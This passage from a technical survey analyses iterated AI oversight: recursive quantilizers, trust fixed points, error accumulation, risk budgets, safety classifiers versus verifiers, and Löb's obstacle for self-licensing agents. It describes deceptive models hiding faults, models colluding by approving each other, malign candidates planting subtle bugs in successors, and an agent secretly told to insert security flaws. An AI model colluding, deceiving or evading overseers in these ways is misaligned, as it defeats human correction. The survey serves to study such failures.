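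Demski has also proposed a system that improves its own standards of evaluation. It uses a quantilizer, a deliberately mild optimiser. An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score, which is dangerous if the score is slightly wrong. A quantilizer takes a "safe distribution", a source of options that are rarely catastrophic, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of them. If a fraction *c* of the options is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most *c*/*q*. With *c* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, that chance is at most one in 10,000.

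In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski applies the quantilizer to its own inputs. Each option it selects contains an answer to the user's problem, a way of scoring options, and a new safe distribution. The next round uses that scoring method and distribution. The process runs until another round makes no difference. Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points" and uses the starting distribution to choose among them.

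But malign options in the first round could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. Feedback against the malign options would achieve nothing at the fixed point, because they would no longer be there. An inspector who examined only the models in use at the end would not find them either.

In a revised version, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, humans supply the first safe distribution and the first scoring function. In later rounds, these come from separately sampled systems, so that no system evaluates itself. Demski points out that the guarantee now weakens with every round. In the simplest case, each round's output becomes the next round's safe distribution, which multiplies the bound by 1/*q*. With *q* at 10%, a bound that starts at one in a million reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

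The risk could still stay small if each round were much better than the last at recognising catastrophes. Demski hoped for an argument along these lines but did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough. Another worry is that the right values have a basin of attraction, but many equally coherent wrong values probably have one too. The humans' first distribution would therefore have to land in the right basin with very high probability.

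In a later comment, Demski suggests sampling only small modifications of the current system and stopping whenever the next step can't be shown to be better than everything before it. One version would require each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe. If that worked, the total risk across all rounds would be at most twice the risk of the first. However, the systems themselves would estimate the risk, and Demski notes that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be a catastrophe.

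### When more trust leads to less

V is monotone because its models only approve. Evaluators also find faults, and then trusting one model can cost another its place.

The trusted set can fail to settle when a model w has a hidden fault that the evaluator can find only with w's help. In the first round, the evaluator works without w, misses the fault and accepts w. In the second round, w joins the evaluator, which now finds the fault and rejects w. In the third round, the evaluator again works without w and accepts it. Adding w to the trusted set removes w from the next one, so the rule is not monotone. Tarski's theorem therefore does not apply, and this example has no fixed point.

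The rule can still produce definite verdicts on other models. Suppose a model is trusted unless a currently trusted model objects to it. Model p objects to q, q objects to r, and w objects to itself. Starting with nobody trusted, the successive sets are:

1. {p, q, r, w}, because nobody is in a position to object.
2. {p}, because the others all face objections.
3. {p, r, w}, because q has lost its place and its objection to r no longer counts.
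4. {p, r}, because w is trusted again and objects to itself.
5. {p, r, w}, because w's objection has gone.

From then on the trusted set alternates between the last two. *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* calls such a pair the extreme oscillating pair. It arises for any anti-monotone rule, meaning one where a larger input never gives a larger output. Applying an anti-monotone rule twice gives a monotone one, so the standard theory applies to every second round. Any fixed points of the original rule lie between the two sets. Members of the smaller set are certain, and members of the larger set are possible. A cautious developer could therefore rely on p and r, reject q, and treat w as undecided.

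"Certain" here means only that the rule keeps giving the same answer. Model p is trusted because nobody objects to it, which would also be true if it hid its faults well. If two models object only to each other, trusting either one alone is a fixed point. Whichever was trusted first stays trusted, even if its accusation is false and the other model is honest.

A developer can stop the oscillation by keeping a permanent record of faults, so that w remains excluded once its fault is known. This works well if people can confirm the fault for themselves once w points it out. If they can't, they are relying on a claim from a model they have just rejected, and a deceptive model could use the same rule to get honest models permanently excluded.

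An invariant can exist even when the rule that maps one set of trusted models to the next is not monotone. To prove a claim about every possible run, the analyser treats each set of trusted models as a single state and tracks collections of states, as it tracked collections of values of x. The function that maps one collection to the next is still monotone. In the example, "q is never trusted after the first round" is a valid invariant even though the process never settles.

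### Extending trust from a good record

When a bound rises from 1 to 1.5, an analyser cannot keep iterating until the bound stops rising, so it widens the bound. People who have watched a system work well for a while face a similar problem, because they must decide whether to rely on it before they have seen its whole lifetime. They usually extend their trust a little at a time.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this practice for aircraft. A type of airliner may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but it might make only a thousand test flights before certification. Regulators need confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet, rather than in the airliner's whole lifetime. If those months go well, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*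 (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to keep the risk acceptable at each stage of such a roll-out.

Extending trust in this way relies on the next stage being no worse than the last. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) quantifies that assumption for a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and is about to drive through a summer. The assessor in the example is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to claim a summer failure rate of at most one in 1,000.

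After 200 summer driving scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in that claim. A further 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise this to about 89.9%, roughly what 120 extra summer scenarios would have achieved. Additional winter scenarios add less and less, because confidence approaches a limit that depends on the assessor's initial assumptions.

The car is the same in both seasons, and the assessor has independent grounds for optimism because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Iterated oversight is a harder case because the model changes in every round, usually to a more capable one, and there is no evidence comparable to the weather statistics that the new model will be no worse.

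The amount of evidence can also mislead. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that when an assessor does not assume that tests are independent, the confidence they can justify rises slowly as failure-free tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. A very long perfect record may be due to tests that repeat one another rather than to a reliable system.

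Widening makes the opposite assumption about unseen models. Suppose developers could measure models' capability on a scale, and the newest candidate has raised the top of the range from 1 to 1.5. An analysis with widening would extend the range to, say, 5, then check that the evaluator can judge every model up to 5 and that a round starting anywhere in that range stays within it. If either check failed, the analyser would try a larger range or raise an alarm. A developer who extends trust instead sees that the evaluator has judged models up to 1.5 correctly, and relies on it for the next one.

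So widening assumes that unseen rounds allow more behaviour than the rounds so far, while extended trust assumes they allow no more. Widening can start from a crude guess because a later pass checks whether the guess was large enough, whereas with extended trust an accident may be the first sign that the guess was bad.

That may be acceptable if accidents are visible and small, which is why airlines start with a small fleet, but less so if a failure is permanent or hidden. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that rolling back a robot's software does not undo what the robot has done, so developers have to set limits on trials before accepting a change. If a model successfully deceives its overseers, the hidden failure adds to its good record.

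Developers extend trust because they can't currently use widening, which requires a sound description of what a round of training could produce. The only sound description available for a general-purpose model is "anything", and an evaluator that used it would reject every candidate.

### Four outcomes

The same small group of models can illustrate each way that iterated oversight can turn out.

If trust grows from a and every approval by a safe model is correct, the process ends at {a, b, c}. This outcome is safe, and it is useful because the developer gains two models that nobody had to check by hand.

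If the evaluator requires a proof about everything a candidate might do, a probably cannot supply one even for b. The trusted set then stays at {a}, and the process is safe but stalled because precision loss leads the evaluator to reject every new candidate. Demski's stopping rule risks the same result, since each extra requirement makes the process more likely to halt early. A developer in this position will also be tempted to loosen the evaluator.

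If the process starts by trusting all five models, or if it comes to trust d and e at the same time, it settles on trusting all five, which is unsafe.

If w joins the group, the trusted set alternates forever between {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, w}. Whether this is dangerous depends on w's fault and on what w does in the rounds when it is trusted.

The developer would notice a stall or an oscillation. The safe and useful outcome and the settled but unsafe one are much harder to tell apart, because in both every trusted model has the approvals it needs and nothing changes from round to round. Polling the trusted models would not help, since d and e would approve each other. The developer needs an anchor, which is information about the truth that enters the loop from outside and does not depend on the models in it. The humans' check of a is the only anchor in the example. Tracing each approval back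 to it would expose d and e.

Two of the papers on self-improving systems propose a similar requirement for practical reasons. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* asks for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says that a revisable evaluator needs a measure of success that the candidate cannot rewrite.

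### Where the mapping strains

The safe set for the loop in x was every number up to 3, and the spending limit on the office-supplies agent is almost as clear. But nobody has a formal definition of safe behaviour for a general-purpose model, so nobody can verify that an evaluator's accepted set contains only safe behaviour. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski doubts that anyone will produce such a definition. If people can't write down what they value, they might have a machine learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they have the machine learn that as well, the same problem recurs one level up. Demski does not expect a perfect specification at any level.

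Developers can still apply the mapping to narrower properties they can define, such as whether an agent has network access. They can also start from a small set of behaviours they are sure about. In the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one commenter suggests a system that reverts to a safe baseline whenever it is outside a list of approved situations, with the list growing over time. This under-approximates the safe set, which is the sound direction. The commenter acknowledges that a short list may stop the system from doing its job.

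The safe set may also change. People change their goals for good reasons, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* says that evaluators have to distinguish authorised changes from drift. A program's specification can change too, but the loop under analysis does not normally help to change it, whereas a model that advises people on what to want may help to change their goals.

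The other difficulty is that soundness is all or nothing, while real evaluators give probabilistic verdicts. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats every evaluator, human or automated, as a fallible, noisy measuring instrument. It describes its results as conditional, and as "bounds under stated assumptions" when the evaluators are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's answer only on the basis of checks the answer has passed, each of which has a bounded chance of passing a false claim.

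The counterpart for iterated oversight is the false acceptance rate, the chance that an unsafe model or change passes a check. A sound evaluator has a rate of zero. If the rate is above zero, the claim that no reachable model is unsafe is generally false, because some unlucky series of rounds lets an unsafe model through. The developer can only ask how likely such a series is, which depends on how the rate changes from round to round and on whether an accepted unsafe model makes the next mistake more likely.

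## Mathematical models of accumulating and shrinking error

Two kinds of error behave differently over many rounds of iterated oversight. Some errors vary in degree, such as a slight tendency to flatter users that each model passes on to the next. Others are all or nothing, such as accepting even one model that sabotages its overseers, which could end any chance of correction.

### Errors that carry over

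Let e(n) measure how far the trusted model in round *n* departs from what its developers intended. Suppose that a share k of this error survives each round and that the round adds a new error b:

e(n+1) = k·e(n) + b

If k is below 1, the error settles at the level where each round removes as much as it adds. Call that level e*. Then e* = k·e* + b, which gives

e* = b/(1 − k)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the distance from e* by k. The step is a contraction, like the heating unit that halved the gap to 20 degrees every hour.

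With k = 0.8 and b = 0.05, the error settles at 0.25. An error that starts at zero rises to 0.05, then 0.09, then 0.122. One that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.53, then 0.474. Both approach 0.25, so correcting a fifth of the error in every round never removes it. The error goes to zero only if b does too. If b comes from an evaluator with a fixed bias, the model ends up with some multiple of that bias.

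The limit is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the limit to 0.5, and raising it to 0.95 doubles it again. At k = 1 nothing gets corrected, and an error that starts at zero grows by 0.05 a round, reaching 1 after 20 rounds. At k = 1.1 the error grows exponentially and is almost 2.9 after 20 rounds.

Regulators of medical software face a version of the case k = 1. If a regulator allows each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the previous version, 20 updates can lose 20 points even though each one passes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep". In their simulations, it occurred regularly under approval policies with no guaranteed error rate. Two policies that did control the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved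 most of the useful updates. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for self-improving models, measures each model's drift from the starting model instead of the previous one, so that small changes can be detected when they add up to a large one.

k can exceed 1 only if later rounds build on a mistake. Gong and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns an inaccurate summary into reusable skills. The skills appear to work, which reinforces the original error.

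A real model has many errors, each with its own k. Suppose no new error is added, and a model starts with an obvious error of size 0.2 that halves every round and a subtle error of size 0.01 that grows by 10% every round. The total falls for six rounds, from 0.21 to about 0.02, then rises, and by round 32 it is above its starting value. A developer who watched only the first six rounds would conclude that the process was correcting itself.

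### A single fatal acceptance

Suppose that accepting even one unsafe model would be fatal. Let pₙ be the chance of accepting an unsafe model in round *n*. It equals the chance that the candidate is unsafe multiplied by the false acceptance rate. If one candidate in ten is unsafe and the evaluator passes one in ten of those, pₙ is 1%.

If rounds fail independently, and round i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of getting through N rounds without a failure is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). The same product gives the success rate of a chain of overseers in which every overseer must succeed. With a constant failure rate of 1% per round, about 37% of processes get through 100 rounds, fewer than 1% get through 500, and the share approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Cutting the rate to 0.1% makes the decline ten times slower, but the share still approaches zero.

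The chance of never failing stays above zero exactly when the pₙ have a finite sum, provided that no single pₙ equals 1. The proof has two halves:

- The number 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the pₙ. If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero.
- If the sum is finite, the chances from some round onwards add up to less than one half. The chance of surviving all those later rounds is then more than one half, and the chance of surviving the finitely many earlier ones is above zero.

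| Chance of failure in round *n* | Sum over all rounds | Survive 100 rounds | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(n+1) | infinite | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(n+1)² | 0.64 | 50.5% | 50% |

In the last row each factor is n(n+2)/(n+1)². Most of the terms cancel in the product, so the chance of survival after N rounds is (N+2)/(2(N+1)), which falls towards one half. Most of the risk comes in the first two rounds, which reduce the chance of survival to three quarters and then two thirds. The middle row shows that a falling failure rate is not enough if it falls too slowly.

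An evaluator with a constant chance of failure in each round, however small, will eventually fail if the rounds never end. To avoid this, the evaluator must keep improving or unsafe candidates must become rarer, fast enough that eventual failure is no longer certain. The risk is much lower for a developer who needs only ten rounds, because a 0.1% chance of failure per round leaves a 99% chance of getting through all of them.

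Rounds of oversight are unlikely to be independent, because successive models share training data and blind spots. Even so, by the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the pₙ. Each pₙ need only count the chance that round *n* is the first to fail, so the bound does not require estimating how an accepted unsafe model would corrupt later rounds.

When rounds are dependent, however, failure isn't certain even if the rounds' failure probabilities sum to infinity. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the seed has a blind spot that makes every round fail, and that otherwise no round fails. Each round then has a 1% chance of failure, so the sum is infinite, but the process has a 99% chance of lasting forever because all the risk comes from the choice of seed.

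### Spending a fixed risk budget

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and uses the union bound to control the total risk. The developer sets a limit, say 5%, on the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement. Test number *k* may use a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of that limit, so the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These fractions add up to 1, which keeps the total risk within the limit. Candidate changes may depend on everything that happened earlier, as long as each test stays within its share given that history. A failed attempt also uses up its share.

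Caution of this kind makes real improvements more likely to be rejected. By the tenth test the allowance is 0.045%. In one model that Wu and colleagues analyse, a small but real improvement passes an ordinary test at the 5% level 29% of the time, but passes the tenth budgeted test less than 5% of the time. No test with that allowance and the same 512 observations could pass it more than 15% of the time. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence in each round has a fixed upper limit, a process with a finite budget almost surely accepts only finitely many changes. Gathering more evidence in later rounds can avoid this.

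The simulations covered 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. With the budget, at most 0.2% of runs adopted a change that was not an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used the 5% significance level. But almost all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and the budgeted runs ended with lower performance in all four settings.

The guarantee also assumes that candidates can't alter the evaluator, its data or the record of the remaining budget. In iterated oversight, the evaluator changes whenever a candidate passes, and the developer would then need a new argument that the new evaluator's tests are valid.

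Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a coding agent around a similar budget. The underlying model is frozen, and the agent may change only the surrounding software and a small add-on to the model. On 52 programming tasks, the complete system solved four more than a control version when both used one strong model, and five more when both used another. Wu and colleagues point out that Sengupta does not prove that the whole system is safe when its own changes shift the data it sees.

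Measurement error can also halt progress. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Its rule accepts a change only if the measured gain on tasks the agent was failing exceeds the measurement error plus the largest loss the rule allows on tasks the agent was doing well. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, the rule allows a loss of up to 0.05 on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measurement errors total 0.03. Once the agent's average score reaches 0.925, no possible gain is large enough for the rule to accept a change. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, can keep accepting improvements beyond that score.

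### Scrivens's limit on classifiers

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether an evaluator can keep the total risk finite without bringing progress to an end. A system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate in round *n*, and TPRₙ (for "true positive rate") the chance that the evaluator accepts a change that is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

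- The sum of the δₙ is finite, which keeps the chance of never accepting an unsafe change above zero.
- The sum of the TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never runs out of accepted improvements.

An evaluator can meet the first condition by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. Scrivens proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier, which accepts or rejects each change based on a summary of the change's features, cannot meet both.

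The main assumption is overlap: any set of feature values that sometimes occurs among safe changes also sometimes occurs among unsafe ones. For each value x, let L(x) be how many times likelier x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. TPRₙ is then the average of L over unsafe changes, counting only the values that the classifier accepts. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, splits this into a part that depends on L and a part that depends on how much the classifier accepts:

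TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α

Here α can be any number above 1 for which the average of L^α over unsafe changes is finite, and C depends on that average. Since β is below 1, TPRₙ may fall more slowly than δₙ, but it has to fall. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p with p above 1, then TPRₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). These terms have a finite sum if pβ is above 1, and the theorem assumes that some α is large enough for this. For example, with p = 2 and α = 3, δₙ falls like 1/n² and TPRₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). The expected number of accepted improvements is then finite, even if the process runs forever.

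Scrivens also calculates how many improvements a classifier could accept in a million steps. Suppose each change gets a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are 1 apart. If the false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1, the best plan is to allow a rate of one in a million at every step. This puts the threshold 4.75 above the centre of the unsafe curve and 3.75 above the centre of the safe one. A safe change has about a 0.000087 chance of clearing it, so the classifier would accept only about 87 changes even if all million were safe. A verifier that accepts half of all safe changes, and no unsafe ones, would accept about 500,000.

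The figure of 87 depends heavily on the separation between the curves. The same calculation gives about 2,900 accepted changes at a separation of 2, and about 40,000 at 3. At 4.75, the classifier accepts half of the safe changes, so it matches the verifier.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the theorem. Some false acceptance rates have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than any power law with p above 1. One such schedule is 1/(n(ln n)²), scaled down so that it starts below 1. Under this schedule, with the bell curves above, the best classifier meets both conditions, but improvements accumulate very slowly and the limit of 87 in a million steps still applies.

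A more important assumption for iterated oversight is that the separation never changes. Developers add each trusted model to the evaluator to make the evaluator better. Suppose a developer wants δₙ to fall as 1/(n+1)² while accepting half of all safe changes. The separation would have to be about 2.4 in round 10, 4.8 in round 1,000 and 7 in round one million. The theorem would not apply to an evaluator that kept improving at this modest pace. But the candidates also change, and the separation could shrink if they become better at looking safe.

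Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only if their separation stays within a fixed limit, which rules out an evaluator that keeps improving. The paper gives the condition for this extension as p above α, but this is an algebra slip, and the proof requires p above α/(α − 1), as before. Scrivens also recommends the million-step limit for changing distributions, but its formula uses one fixed separation.

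### Verifying changes near a safe model

Scrivens's alternative to a classifier is a verifier that accepts only small changes to a system already shown to be safe. Suppose a neural network steers a robot, and in a fixed set of test journeys the robot never comes closer to an obstacle than a margin m. Suppose also that changing the network's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L·d, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Any network within a distance m/L of the original must then avoid every obstacle on those journeys. These networks form a ball around the original, and the verifier accepts a change only if the new network lies inside it.

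In abstract-interpretation terms, the verifier soundly over-approximates what the changed network might do, so it rejects many safe networks outside the ball. It is also a yes-or-no rule, so the theorem would apply to it if there were overlap, but there is none because the ball contains only safe networks. The verifier succeeds because someone has established a region with no unsafe networks in it, and a classifier with access to such a region could succeed too.

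*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compared the two approaches on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed the two conditions. One had learned its training examples perfectly, but its false acceptance rates summed to 52, while its acceptance rates on safe changes summed to 66.

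These failures are weaker evidence than they appear. A classifier with a constant false acceptance rate automatically fails the finite-sum condition, however low the rate. In three further simulated systems, the measured separation between safe and unsafe changes was below 0.1, so the classifiers had very little information for telling them apart.

The verifier also had easier changes to judge. When given random changes as large as those the classifiers faced, it accepted none in 200 steps. In another test, with changes about 30 times smaller, it accepted all 500 proposals. Because the steps differ so much in size, comparing 87 with 500,000 shows little about how much either system would improve.

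The system can travel beyond the first ball by moving to its edge, running a full safety check on the new network and drawing a new ball around it. Scrivens tested this on a simulated robot arm with obstacles, using five random seeds. Performance improved in all five runs, and four had no false acceptances. The fifth had six in 400 checks. A valid Lipschitz constant would have ruled these out, but Scrivens had estimated the constant from samples. In a typical run, the safety margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls and the radius shrank from 0.084 to 0.005, so the process was close to stalling.

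The largest test covered 200 steps of further training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 158 steps, and the other 42 went to a full safety check of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was unsafe at the end. Scrivens concludes that the method works with any safety check. The result also shows that the ten-prompt check established little about the safety of the accepted steps, since a ball around a model is safe only if the model at its centre is safe.

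The Lipschitz constant was again an estimate, multiplied by five for caution. Scrivens has also derived provable bounds for networks of this design, but at a similar size they allow only about two training steps inside the ball. The radius in the ten-prompt experiment assumed a margin of 1.0, but the real margin was probably much smaller, since a score of 0.98 already counted as unsafe in the 50-prompt experiment.

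A developer using this method for iterated oversight would need a first model known to be safe, and a reliable full check each time the process moved to a new ball. The full check anchors the process, and the verifier only reduces how often the developer needs it. The method also can't be applied to a new model trained from scratch, because its parameters would be far from its predecessor's.

### Holding violations at a chosen rate

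Calibrated Collective Oversight aims for a low rate of violations instead of none. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider an agent that proposes several actions at each step, including a safe default such as doing nothing. A panel of weaker overseers scores every action. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the default, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

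usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ sets the level of caution. After each step, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is 1 if there was a violation and 0 if not, α is the target violation rate, and η is the step size. With a target of 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe step lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe steps cancel the increase from one violation.

If the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from the default, then above some level of λ the system always chooses the default, which by assumption causes no violations. So λ can't rise much beyond that level. The total rise in λ equals η times the number of violations in excess of the target, so the excess is bounded too. The average violation rate is therefore at most α plus a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

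Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task, and in about half the tasks it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. Without oversight, the system chose a flawed patch in 55% of tasks and solved 29%. With a 5% target for flawed patches, it chose one in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3%. Always taking the default would have solved 12%. With a 20% target, it chose a flawed patch in 17.0% of tasks and solved 17.7%.

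So weak overseers can hold a stronger agent close to a chosen violation rate, but at any constant rate above zero, violations accumulate without limit. A target of 5% allows about 50 violations in 1,000 steps, and if violations were independent, the chance of having none in 100 steps would be 0.6%. The controller also becomes less cautious whenever the record is good, until a violation occurs. With a target of zero, λ would never fall, so the total number of violations would be finite, but the controller could still learn how cautious to be only after violations occurred. The method suits errors that developers can observe and repair, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

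### Trust as reduced monitoring

All these models set the amount of checking by a fixed rule, but in practice people check less when checking takes a lot of time or money, or when a system has behaved well. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as reduced monitoring and models how it evolves between users and developers of AI. A user and a developer interact over repeated rounds, ten in the simulations. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check the AI and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Some of these users check every round, while others check less often after several good rounds. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

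In the model, each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so no developer behaves well only until users stop checking. A deceptive AI would use this strategy, so the results may make trust based on a good record look safer than it is.

The analysis finds three simple long-run regimes that can be stable:

- Nobody adopts AI and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI harms its users.
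- Everybody adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI still benefits its users and the penalty for making it is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

If unsafe AI harms users and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, both the first and the last regime are stable, and where the population starts determines which one it reaches.

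Monitoring matters most when the penalty is too small to deter unsafe development by itself. In the main simulations, a developer gains 4 from each round of adoption, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one earns 3.5. If users check and leave after the first round, the unsafe developer's average falls to 0.39 a round. If every user is willing to adopt, developers earn more by being safe once more than about 11% of users check.

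When the monitoring cost was low, developers in these simulations became safe despite the small penalty. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, an eighth of what users gained from safe AI, the population cycled as users stopped checking safe developers, developers became unsafe, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, adoption collapsed and developers stayed unsafe. Safe development survived higher costs when users and developers learned by trial and error and kept trying other strategies. With 10% of choices made at random, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2.

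## Proof systems that vouch for their successors

An evaluator that accepted only candidates with a correct proof of safety would have a false acceptance rate of zero, so no risk would build up over the rounds. In the strictest form of iterated oversight, every AI system in a series must prove that its successor is safe before handing over to it. Logicians found the main limits of this approach long before anyone proposed it for AI.

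### What a proof system can prove about itself

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Numbers can encode proofs, as they encode any text in a computer, so T can prove statements about what it proves.

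Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, shows that if T is consistent, T cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains in terms of trust. One proof system trusts another about a statement if the first proves "if the second proves this statement, it is true". By Löb's theorem, T can trust itself only about statements that it already proves.

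To see why, suppose T trusts itself about a statement φ. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then φ is true". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. T can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so T also proves that it proves S. Combining the two, T proves φ.
2. T trusts itself about φ, so φ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if T proves S, then φ is true. That is S itself, so T has proved S.
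4. T can check that proof, so it proves that T proves S. Together with S, this gives φ.

Gödel's theorem follows if φ is the statement 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", or that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

### Why an agent cannot license its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI agents. Suppose agent A takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same T.

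1. B will face situations that A has not worked through, so A cannot check B's actions one by one. It needs a general proof that whatever B does is safe.
2. A can read B's code and prove that B takes an action only if T proves that action safe.
3. To conclude that B's actions are safe, A also needs to prove, for every action open to B, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves the action safe. If T proved it about every action, T would prove every action safe, including the unsafe ones.

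So A cannot approve B, even if T is sound and B would never do anything that A would reject. For the same reason, A cannot approve a faster version of itself. B could instead propose actions, with A checking the proof for each one before B acts. A would then not need to trust B, but B could never act without A's check.

An agent can license a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic with some facts about the world, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. An agent that uses T₂ can license one that uses T₁, which can license one that uses T₀, and the chain ends there. Starting from T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred successors, but each could prove less than the agent that built it, even though the aim was to build more capable agents.

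### Ways round the obstacle

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each trusts the next. Agents built on it can fail in another way, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is that some agent eventually presses a button. The first agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the goal will be met, so it builds the successor and leaves the button alone. The successor reasons the same way, as does every agent after it, so the button is never pressed.

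Another design, parametric polymorphism, replaces the number of remaining levels of trust with an unknown number κ, which falls by one in each generation. No agent ever learns the value of κ, so each can treat its successor as it treats itself. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that such an agent can always license another. But the proofs depend on κ still being above zero, which the agents cannot prove.

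*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. This lets one agent accept another's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. The paper's solution is to let the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some of the code off limits.

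One could also change the logic. Löb's proof uses self-referential sentences and three conditions, one of which is that if T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves that sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-reference, and presents two that stay consistent. Any such logic has to drop something that Löb's proof uses. Without the condition above, for example, an agent could know something without knowing that it knows it.

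Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the problem altogether. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that a heuristic estimator, which weighs arguments instead of proving theorems, could trust itself. For example, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) proves that every finite set of its axioms has a ZFC proof of consistency, and any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. This is a reason to expect ZFC to be consistent, although ZFC cannot turn it into a proof. A later argument could overturn this expectation, so this kind of trust comes without a guarantee.

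*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) keep their properties from one generation to the next. An agent with badly mistaken probabilities might also meet such conditions, and would then pass on its mistakes just as reliably.

### Adding trust from outside

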